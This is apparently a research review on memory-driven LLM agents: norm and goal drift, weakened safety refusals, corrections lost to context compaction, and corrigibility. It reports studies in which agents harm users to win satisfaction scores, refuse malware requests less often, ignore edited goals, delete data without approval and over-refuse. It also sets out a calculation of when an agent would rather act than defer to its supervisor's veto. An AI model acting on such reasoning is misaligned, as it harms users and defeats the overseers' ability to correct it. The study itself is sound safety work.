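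Delay can make a true belief look false. In another DiscoveryWorld problem, agents had to find out which soil nutrients make a seed grow. An early version of EvoBelief found the right rule but retired it because nothing had grown. The harness had not checked whether there was a seed in the soil. The revised version counts a missing plant as evidence only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. With this and other changes, EvoBelief completed 75% of the normal problems and 83% of the harder ones, though its lead over the best alternatives could be due to chance. The support agent would need a similar check, since a cancellation the day before an engineer's visit tells us little about whether repairs keep customers.

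Some outcomes are hard to check. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes two sets of diagnosis tasks, in which an agent makes progress by reaching uncertain conclusions. Its system, PoS, checks each update to the agent's beliefs for contradictions and for support in the evidence so far. It also looks for "belief trapping", in which an agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal, and steers trapped agents towards new evidence. PoS had the best overall results on all four benchmarks with each of three models.

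In diagnosis tasks, however, PoS measures progress by how much the agent's confidence changes:

d = ½ Σ |c_t(x) − c_{t−1}(x)|,

where c_t(x) is the agent's confidence in conclusion x at step t. A step counts as progress if d exceeds a threshold, whether or not the agent has moved closer to the truth. If the support agent became steadily more certain that price was the problem, it would appear to be making progress. The check against evidence might catch this, but only if the transcripts contained evidence of another cause.

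Experiments could provide that evidence, but they are harder to run on people. BeliefWeaver can test a diagnosis in a copy of a computer system, but a company would have to experiment on its real customers. To compare discounts with repairs, it would have to treat similar customers differently and accept that some would leave as a result. EvoBelief suggests risk limits or human approval for costly or irreversible experiments.

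EvoBelief also requires a learned rule to pass a test before it influences the agent, but it doesn't require this of the expectations in the model's weights. Those apply from the start, and the agent uses them whenever no rule has qualified. If the price theory came from the model's training, it would never have to pass the test, but a rival theory would. With noisy evidence and few experiments, the rival might never qualify, and the agent would go on offering discounts.

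## Does accumulated experience change an agent's goals and safety norms?

EvoBelief and similar designs let an agent revise its beliefs while its goals stay fixed. But Argyris and Schön include values among their governing variables. An agent that learns from stored experience may start to act on different values even if nobody edits its instructions.

A norm can change through *deliberate revision* or *drift*. In deliberate revision, someone examines the norm and changes it for a reason, as the chemical firm's managers could have done by asking why they had adopted their standard of growth. In drift, the norm stops guiding behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. On this reading of the theory, drift isn't double-loop learning, because it involves no inquiry.

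Suppose a second norm in the telephone company's instructions requires the support agent to tell customers whose faults have lasted more than 30 days that they can leave without a fee. The agent might notice that this rule conflicts with its retention target and ask the company which matters more, which would be a step towards deliberate revision. Or it might drift, mentioning the rule less and less because customers who hear about it tend to leave, while its instructions stay the same.

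### Stored successes and weaker refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent's self-improvement *misevolution* when it has unintended and harmful results. The paper reports examples in agents that retrained their own models, built tools, reorganised their workflows or accumulated memory. The memory experiments are the most relevant here because the model's weights did not change.

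In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and stored the strategies it distilled from them in memory. This raised its success rate on such problems from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory but only 54.4% with it, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, the remaining 25% were neither clear refusals nor successful attacks.

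The memory may not have caused the whole drop in refusals. The prompt that contained it also included an instruction to use past strategies to help complete the current task, while the original prompt only described a helpful coding assistant. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

A second experiment tested decisions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each of 40 cases, the researchers wrote six records of past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful. None of the seven models made an unsafe decision without these records. The table shows how many decisions a human judge considered unsafe when the models had the records, out of ten cases in each field.

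| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. This explanation fits the finance results better than the medical ones, where every model failed at least half the cases.

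In one service case, a customer asked about the exchange policy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. In its records, refunds had a 99.5% success rate and policy explanations had a 2% success rate. In a medical case, a user reported being shot in the chest. Gemini recommended rest and steady breathing because advice to visit an emergency room had a 1% success rate in its records.

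In these cases, the agent's instructions already defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the agent learned from the records how to reach that score. Although this looks like a change of goal, it is closer to what Argyris and Schön call single-loop learning, under a bad norm. The models broke unwritten norms, such as answering the question and protecting the user's life, that they had followed when they had no statistics suggesting that doing so would lower their scores.

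The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B behaved steadily until its safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues plausibly attribute the collapse to this incident, but they tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds and don't report rerunning the simulation without the incident. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which repeated rewards for breaking a rule moved initially well-behaved agents towards unaligned behaviour.

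### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Those service records openly rewarded bad decisions. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience with harmless tasks could also weaken safety. The agents built up memories from ordinary website or household tasks, then received harmful requests with the three most relevant memories in their context. The table shows the percentage of test cases with an unsafe outcome before and after the agents gained this experience.

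| Model | Browser tasks | Other web tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |

Three smaller Qwen models also became less safe on all three tests. Some of the changes were small, and there were only 100 browser tasks, but safety declined in all 21 comparisons.

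Zhao and colleagues attribute this to an *execution bias*. Memories of harmless tasks contain many examples of how to finish a job and few of when to decline one. Annotators who examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe attributed most of them to memories that encouraged the agent to act. Some of these memories described general procedures, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Others described actions that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a flame. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

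Part of the increase may reflect greater competence instead of weaker norms. In the household tests, annotators attributed 18% to 39% of the changed cases, depending on the model, to memories that helped the agent format its answer correctly. Without those memories, a formatting failure, rather than a safety norm, had kept the agent from completing the harmful task.

To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra detail in the instructions. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on the browser tasks was 37% originally, 51% with memories and 38% with the longer instructions, so length is an unlikely explanation. However, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that meaningless text in place of real lessons could help an agent just as much. A test with nonsense labelled as experience would show whether memories also weaken safety regardless of their content.

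The unsafe rate usually rose early and did not come back down. For Qwen3-32B, the lasting increase was modest, from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps of harmless work.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. Records of refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, which the researchers interpret as over-refusal. A support agent with many records of refusing fraudulent refunds might start refusing legitimate ones too.

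### Which agents hold their goals over a long run?

Researchers studying *goal drift* test whether an agent keeps following the goal in its instructions as a task goes on. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. For example, an agent might have to maximise profit while receiving emails and news stories that encouraged concern for emissions but never directly told it to change its goal. All four models drifted to some extent. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Stating the goal more emphatically reduced drift in every model.

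Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total,

where B_goal is the money in investments that fit the assigned goal, B_other is the money in those that fit the competing goal, and B_total is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its money in the right investments and 20% in the wrong ones would score 0.2.

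Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

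In another test, the agents had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The others invested new money for profit but kept the old low-emission holdings, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. This resembles adding a correct note to memory without removing the old ones.

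An agent's history can even outweigh a person's change to its goal. When Menon and colleagues edited the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old one. Claude with extended reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Whether drift persists also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, most models recovered from an inherited history of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In both settings the history was in the current context, so these experiments don't test persistent memory directly. A harness that retrieves old transcripts could plausibly have the same effect.

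### How a score can displace an instruction

Together, these findings suggest how the support agent could stop following the 30-day rule. Suppose its harness saves each conversation with a label showing whether the customer stayed:

1. *Score.* The agent tells a customer with a six-week-old fault that she can leave without a fee. She leaves, and the harness labels the conversation a failure.
2. *Store.* The record includes what the agent did and the result, but not the company's reason for requiring the disclosure.
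3. *Retrieve.* Another customer calls about an old fault. The harness finds that failure, along with several successes in which the agent offered a bill credit and didn't mention the right to leave.
4. *Act.* The agent treats keeping the customer as the measure of a good answer, so it offers a credit and leaves out the disclosure.
5. *Repeat.* The customer stays, and the harness stores another success.

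The agent may still state the 30-day rule correctly when asked, but the rule has become an espoused theory that no longer guides the agent's behaviour.

Shao and colleagues' transcripts support the middle of this account, since Gemini cited the recorded success rates to justify its decisions. But the stored standard was the same as the one in the instructions, so the transcripts don't show a stored standard displacing a different one. A better test would give three groups of agents the same instructions and the same recorded actions, but score the actions by retention in the first group, by compliance with the rule in the second, and not at all in the third. If only the first group stopped making the disclosure, the retention scores would be responsible. If the third group stopped too, imitation would be enough to explain the change, as Zhao and colleagues' execution bias suggests.

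An agent can also lose a norm because its harness drops it from the context. Long-running agents often summarise old context to save space, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that these summaries can silently omit rules. The summaries tend to keep strong general prohibitions but are more likely to drop rules specific to one deployment, such as the 30-day disclosure. Keeping such rules outside the part of the context that the harness summarises is an easy safeguard, but it works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly.

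Restoring the text of a norm may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original description. A model rated how decisively the agent answered five difficult questions. The rating was 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. But the stored interactions included some with users who preferred quick, confident answers. The agent may have remembered what those users wanted, and might have become more decisive even if its description had never changed.

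### Has an agent deliberately revised a norm?

In *MicroVerse* (2026), Ng, Joshi and colleagues explicitly invited agents to revise their norms. They placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed original profile and an editable copy containing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Once a character had accumulated enough important memories, the model compared the two profiles and decided whether to revise the copy.

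Across nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another revised its profile five times, eventually describing itself as capable of self-deception, but never completed a trade.

These characters examined their stated norms and changed them, which is more than the drift experiments show. But Ng and colleagues point out that a new profile doesn't show that an agent's conduct or lasting values have changed. Showing the model both profiles may also have suggested that it should change something. The experiment is therefore evidence that the characters revised their espoused theories, but it provides little evidence about their theories-in-use.

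Claude Sonnet 4 came closer in behaviour when Shao and colleagues gave it a version of the gunshot case. It told the user to call emergency services, even though such advice had received poor satisfaction scores. It argued that the scores probably came from cases that weren't emergencies, and that safety had to come before satisfaction. The agent examined the standard it had been given and gave a good reason to set it aside. But it applied a norm it presumably already had from training, and it did not replace the standard for future cases.

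Coding agents can also depart from their instructions openly. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, told agents to favour speed over an extra security check while comments in the code urged the opposite. By the ninth of 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking this instruction in every run, though it rarely broke the opposite instruction, to favour security. A second model judged that it had planned all its violations of the speed instruction. But the reasons came from other people's comments, and the agent was again favouring a value it already had.

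None of these studies shows an agent examining a norm, replacing it for a reason and consistently acting on the replacement. To test for this in the support agent, researchers could vary the consequences of its retention target, so that persuading customers to stay harms them in one group and benefits them in the other. The agent should question the target mainly in the first group and explain how it conflicts with the company's other norms. If the company approved a new target, the agent should apply it in both renewal letters and phone calls, including after a reset. The company's approval matters because an agent could meet the other conditions and still have no right to change its employer's goals.

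*Ouroboros* (2026) describes one way to organise such changes. Its coding agent may rewrite its own code, prompts and identity profile under a review process, but it can't delete a protected set of principles, and its operator can always shut it down. These rules make deliberate revision possible, but they aren't evidence that the agent revises norms well.

### Are the norms stable underneath?

A sceptic could argue that the agent's real norms are in its weights and instructions, which these experiments mostly did not change, and that memory affects only borderline decisions. There is good evidence for part of this argument. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made no unsafe decisions in the finance cases, even with misleading records, and most newer models kept to their goals in the stock test until they inherited another agent's mistakes.

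The evidence that norms persist is stronger for trained norms than for norms given in instructions. GPT-5 mini gave up an instruction to favour speed but still favoured security. But trained norms can also give way. When Saebo and colleagues told Grok Code Fast 1 to protect privacy, it sometimes exported personal data after reading comments that favoured more useful data. Qwen3-Coder refused only about half of requests for malware once it had a memory of ordinary programming, even though such requests are clear cases for refusal.

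Small changes can still matter when an agent makes thousands of decisions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that had memories of user preferences, such as thrift or impatience, on tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The memories led to worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the problem, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But a support agent could make the same kind of error if it remembered that a customer likes to save money and booked the cheapest repair for a dangerous electrical fault, even while it kept its norm of keeping customers safe.

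## What does this mean for correcting an agent during a long deployment?

Suppose a supervisor at the telephone company reads the support agent's transcripts and tells it that most of these customers are leaving because their faults are still open, so it should check for an open fault before offering a discount. The supervisor wants this one correction to hold for months. Whether that is realistic depends on two separate properties of the agent.

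*Corrigibility* is an agent's willingness to accept correction. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls goals corrigible if they allow changes that people request through designated channels. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong showed in 2015 that building an agent with a stable indifference to correction was still an unsolved design problem. *Correctability* is how far people can change a deployed agent's conduct in ways that last and generalise. A willing agent is hard to correct if its harness loses the supervisor's instruction overnight, while an unwilling one may be fairly correctable if the company controls its memory files and the software blocks forbidden actions.

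An experiment with an email agent shows why the difference matters. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions. The harness then replaced the long conversation with a summary (*compaction*), and the agent received a scripted message to continue. It deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Nothing suggests that the agent had become less willing to obey. But when the researchers restated the instruction straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the lost instruction was only part of the problem.

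### The path of a correction

The supervisor's correction has to get through six steps, and it can fail at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | The agent recognises a lasting correction | It takes the remark to be about one customer |
| Written | It stores the correction accurately | The note says "don't offer discounts" and omits the open fault |
| Retrieved | The harness supplies the note when it is relevant | The next caller mentions only the price, so a search for similar notes misses it |
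| Applied | The agent acts on the note | It repeats the note in its plan, then offers a discount |
| Generalised | It also changes its renewal letters | It changes only its phone calls |
| Kept | The change survives summaries, resets and later edits | A summary drops it in the third week |

If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the correction would succeed only 53% of the time.

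Some corrections are hard to detect because people phrase them casually. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". The system in the paper looks for words such as "wrong" and "instead", then passes any messages that remain unclear to a language model.

An agent can also receive a correction without updating its memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that save a user's doubtful claims in their notes. Retracting a claim in conversation helped less than telling the agent to edit its notes. Two turns of editing cut later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one harness and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, although about three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. Lowering the status of all the saved claims worked slightly better than editing. *When Errors Become Memories*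 (2026) reports that repairing the memory worked better than repairing the conversation, and that repairing both nearly stopped the error from spreading.

Writing to memory also introduces errors. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into omission, corruption and hallucination. In its example of corruption, a system read a text that placed Voltaire in the 18th century but recorded him as belonging to the 17th. The researchers trained a model to update memory while a second model checked each change against the source and the previous memory. This reduced omissions by 40%, corruptions by 79% and hallucinations by 50%, compared with the best competing method for each type of error.

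A note can also be broader than what the user said. *The Memory Trap* (2026) finds that such notes can lead to unsafe acts in situations the user never had in mind. The conversations behind these notes are all harmless, so a filter for malicious content would not flag them. Keeping the original wording is not a complete remedy, because the agent may overgeneralise even from a raw transcript.

Retrieval usually relies on similarity between the note and the current request. This works for finding a note about revenue figures when someone asks about a company's revenue, but it may miss the rule about currency symbols, because the question need not resemble that rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system therefore supplies formatting rules at the start of every task and other rules only when the relevant data appears.

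Even a correction that is in the model's context may have little effect. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one person's history of correcting coding agents to build 19 new tasks, with 29 checks on whether the agent followed that person's preferences. The table shows averages over six models.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
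| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit tests of its work | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made almost no difference, while testing the agent's work against them added 16 points. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction and put it in its plan, but didn't apply it in the finished work. If a supervisor asks an agent whether it has understood a correction, the answer is therefore mainly evidence of its espoused theory, meaning the rules it says it follows.

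### Ten corrections or one

The price theory might affect ten kinds of work, including cancellation calls, renewal letters, the order in which the agent rings customers back and what it writes in complaint summaries. If the agent responds to a correction by storing only "ask about faults on cancellation calls", it fixes one of these and may need nine more corrections, each made only after someone notices the problem. One correction may be enough if it leads the agent to give up the price theory.

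Some memory systems do carry corrections to new cases. Vahdat and Vaezipoor wrote corrections to an agent's work on one company and tested the agent on another, in 71 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent followed the corrections 10% of the time without memory, 12% with Mem0 and 55% with a simple search over old transcripts. It followed them 95% of the time when a model had rewritten them as direct rules and the harness supplied each rule when it applied. The same team built the benchmark, the scoring rules and the winning system, so the 95% probably overstates how well the system works.

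Zhou and colleagues froze each agent's memory after a learning period, then gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory broke at least one of the user's preferences in every round. It did so in 93% of rounds with Mem0 and 39% with TellOnce, which turns corrections into rules and tests. On travel planning, the rates were 56% without memory, 48% with Mem0 and 13% with TellOnce. The users were simulated.

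Both experiments mainly show an agent following an instruction in a new case, which is easier than revising an assumption. A rule about how to report one company's revenue plainly applies to the next company, whereas "ask about faults on cancellation calls" doesn't mention renewal letters. The closest test of broader learning gave GPT-5.6 Sol feedback on the quality of its work on 60 coding tasks. Its first attempts at 49 new tasks then scored 38.6, compared with 37.0 without the feedback. Needing one correction instead of ten is a good reason to want agents that revise assumptions, but none of these studies measured that reduction.

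A broad correction can also do harm in many situations. An agent that stops all discounts will lose the customers who really are leaving because of the price. In one of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's scenarios, the agent behaved correctly with no memory, but with three of their simpler memory designs it applied an old correction where it didn't belong and scored zero. TellOnce is meant to prevent this by recording the conditions and exceptions along with the rule, and it leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear.

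### How long does a correction last?

Compaction is the best-studied threat. Wang and colleagues placed instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Instructions about how to do the work were kept least often. Emphatic wording helped a little, and so did repetition, up to a point. With just 10,000 tokens to summarise, the better systems kept about 90% of the instructions in one type of conversation.

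*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 81%, from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Differences between the studies make the two results less contradictory. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and many of their conversations were separate exchanges joined together, with a single instruction near the start. The real sessions each had one continuous subject. The 81% also averages very different kinds of instruction. The next summary lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was asked to build from its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

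Most corrections are of the vulnerable kinds, and a long deployment involves many summaries. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that Codex, Claude Code and other widely used coding agents build each summary on the previous one, so a later summary can't restore what an earlier one left out. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating through long programming tasks. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.9 from the tenth. If every summary had lost rules at the rate of the first, almost none would have remained by the tenth, so the rate of loss evidently varies widely between rules or between models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

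Keeping instructions outside the summary, which *Governance Decay* calls constraint pinning, is an effective safeguard. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list every lasting constraint. The harness attached this list to each summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Over a long deployment, the company would also have to remove constraints from the list when it withdrew them.

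Later edits to persistent memory can also undo a correction. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes said it was in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen. One update corrected the location, but a later one made it wrong again. The notes also said that a pot contained an unknown substance, although the agent kept observing that the pot was empty. That claim became vague and then vanished without ever being corrected, so an old belief can disappear from a memory file without the agent having revised it.

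Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting can also degrade a lesson. The company should therefore store the supervisor's exact words and the date, and treat any shorter rule as a summary that it can regenerate from the original.

### Cleaning the notes while the mistake remains

By the time the supervisor steps in, the agent has already sent letters, booked visits and closed complaints. The company could edit the agent's history to read as if everything had gone well. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone removes errors from the history without undoing their effects in the world.

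In the first experiment, an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right entry for each slot. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent made a wrong entry, then restored each run and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The wrong entry was still in the plan every time, and only the history differed.

| Version of the history | Next few open slots filled correctly |
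|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note that names the error and gives the right entry | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show the agent making the right entry | 43.7% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contain the right answer, so its presence can't explain why the note helped and the rewritten history hurt. The new model may have treated the rewritten slot as finished and moved on, but that explains at most part of the loss. Most of the loss came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. About three-quarters of the truthful note's benefit came from the one slot it named, so the note looks more like a surface fix than a lesson about how the agent had gone wrong.

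The second experiment used simulated apps. Immediately after an agent changed a database, the researchers varied whether the receipt reported success or failure and, separately, whether the database contained the change. When the change was missing, a false receipt of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was there, a true receipt of success raised it from 38% to 49%. In tasks that involved adding a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it a second time in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% when the receipt was true. A support agent could book two engineers for the same fault this way.

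The two receipts differed in wording as well as truth, and the wording may account for some of the effect. The researchers also edited single entries and did not test a complete memory system. But the basic situation was common in unedited runs. In 393 of the 1,074 where an agent declared itself finished, the plan contained a wrong entry that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. For the telephone company, the safer correction is a true and specific note, such as "this customer got a discount on 3 June, and her fault is still open", followed by a repair.

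### Could an agent revise its reasons to defer?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is willing to be corrected. But an agent must be able to revise its assumptions to stop repeating its errors, and that ability may also lead it to revise the belief that it should listen to its supervisor.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent has a plan that gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and the agent is confident to degree p that it is good. Acting without asking is worth

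p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. Now suppose the agent lets the supervisor veto the plan, and believes that the supervisor judges plans correctly with probability r. The plan goes ahead if it is good and the supervisor recognises this, or if it is bad and the supervisor misses the problem. Asking is therefore worth

pr − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r − 1.

Asking is better only if the agent trusts the supervisor's judgement (r) more than its own (p). With p = 0.8 and r = 0.9, asking is worth 0.7 and acting alone 0.6. If experience lowers the agent's estimate of r to 0.7, asking is worth only 0.5, so the agent does better acting alone. The agent has revised a factual belief about the supervisor while keeping the same goal.

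The support agent could easily collect misleading evidence for that revision. Customers are more likely to leave when the supervisor makes the agent tell them about their right to leave without a fee, so a memory that scores calls by retention will record the supervisor's instruction as a mistake.

*The Veto Variable* lists related weaknesses in the theory that uncertainty makes agents defer. The theory requires the agent to be suitably unsure of its objective and to regard human interventions as sensible evidence about it. If the agent could get the same information elsewhere, it might prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Hudson tries to avoid relying on the agent's opinion of people. In his construction, the agent predicts how much reward an action would earn if the agent could block changes to its goal at no cost, and pursues that predicted reward without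 looking further ahead. Since the prediction already assumes that blocking is free, blocking a change should gain the agent nothing. Hudson tested this in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, on language models.

None of this shows that current agents make such calculations. *Decision Context* contains a milder sign of the same tension. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor attached a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed level or fell slightly on every model, because the model sometimes weighed the reason and decided to override the rule. They advise leaving the reasons out, which may be right for a safety rule. But Argyris wanted people to state their reasons so that others could test them, and an agent that never learns why a rule exists can't tell the company when the reason no longer holds.

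### Beliefs for the agent, norms for people

One compromise is to let agents revise their beliefs about the world but allow only people to change the agents' norms. The support agent could on its own drop the price theory, but it would need permission to change its retention target. This would allow most of the useful learning described so far and guard against the drift in norms that accumulated experience can cause.

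However, a new factual belief can lead an agent to stop following a norm even if the norm's wording stays the same. Suppose the company requires the agent to confirm a caller's identity before discussing an account. After 500 calls without an impostor, the agent writes "the identity check is redundant" in its memory and starts to skip it. The proposed division would allow this, because the agent still accepts that it must protect customers' accounts and has only changed its mind about what this requires.

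One response is to demand more evidence, as EvoBelief does by requiring support from separate episodes. This works poorly for rare dangers. Even if no impostor appears in 500 calls, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would mean 600 impostors in 100,000 calls. The identity check may also be why few people attempt impersonation. Once the agent stops checking, it no longer collects the evidence that could prove it wrong.

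*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) identifies another weakness in counting supporting cases: the count shows how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. An agent had repeatedly derived the lesson that it should keep requesting pages of results until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. It assumed that the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had previously passed. When the developers corrected the rule by hand, the score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0.

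A second reply is to record *provenance*, or where each belief came from. If the note about the identity check is labeled "inferred by the agent from 500 calls", the harness can stop it from overriding a rule labeled "set by the company". These labels help only if software enforces them, both when a note enters memory and when the agent uses it.

*Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026) describes PLACE, a system that controls both how memory is updated and which entries the model sees. When a trusted update arrives, such as a new flight time, PLACE finds the entry it replaces, changes it and reads the memory back to confirm the change. When a question arrives, PLACE filters the memory so that the model sees only entries that fit the question's subject, scope and date. In a test of 302 conversational turns with Qwen2.5-7B, the update control raised the accuracy of stored facts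 from 49% to 100%. With those facts correct, changing only irrelevant history still altered 6 of 48 answers, and the filter reduced this to none. The memory, the entries shown and the answer were all correct for 0% of questions with neither control, 42% with the update control alone and 67% with both.

Adding PLACE's second control lowered the average accuracy of the larger model's answers from 79% to 71%, though it raised the smaller model's slightly. More importantly, the researchers supplied the trusted updates, so PLACE did not have to resolve the hard questions about the identity check, which are whether a remark is a correction and whether the speaker has the authority to make it.

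Requiring human approval settles who has the authority to revise an agent's assumptions. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a *dual-loop* process for writing software. In the inner loop, a language model writes a program, automatic checks test it, and the model tries again after each failure. This loop assumes that the specification, the statement of what the program must do, is right. If failures persist, the system stops attributing them to the program and passes the problem to a person, who may revise the specification. The model may draft and carry out changes to the specification or the checks, but it may never approve them.

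Chen and Cheng start from the architect Christopher Alexander's theory of design, but their process closely resembles single-loop learning by the model and double-loop learning by people. In their process, a record of passing a check never justifies removing it as redundant, because past compliance can't show that the model has absorbed the standard behind it. Their evidence comes from a project-management system that they built and rebuilt this way, with 64 specifications, about 1,300 generated tests and 28 checks that can block a change. It shows that the process can run on a real project. It is weaker evidence for support work, where repeated failure is an unreliable sign of a problem. An agent that skips the identity check will finish its calls faster and may please its customers, so nothing in the inner loop would send the problem to a person. Chen and Cheng also have people observe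 how the finished system behaves in use, and a support deployment would have to rely mostly on that slower method to catch such problems.

A supervisor can't approve every new belief about customers either. It would be more practical to sort beliefs by what the agent would do with them than by whether they are factual. The agent could freely revise a belief that only changes which offer it makes, but it would need approval before acting on one that leads it to skip, weaken or narrow a safeguard. Where possible, the harness should enforce the safeguard itself, for example by keeping the account closed until the identity check is complete, whatever the agent believes about the check. This does not work for norms such as treating customers fairly, which have no single step that software can enforce.

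The last reply is *rollback*, restoring an earlier state when a revision turns out badly. Restoring the memory file is easy if the harness keeps old versions, but the agent may have already sent letters or disclosed account details, and the consequences are harder to undo. Pakhomov and colleagues' results suggest that restoring the file without correcting those consequences can make the agent's next decisions worse.

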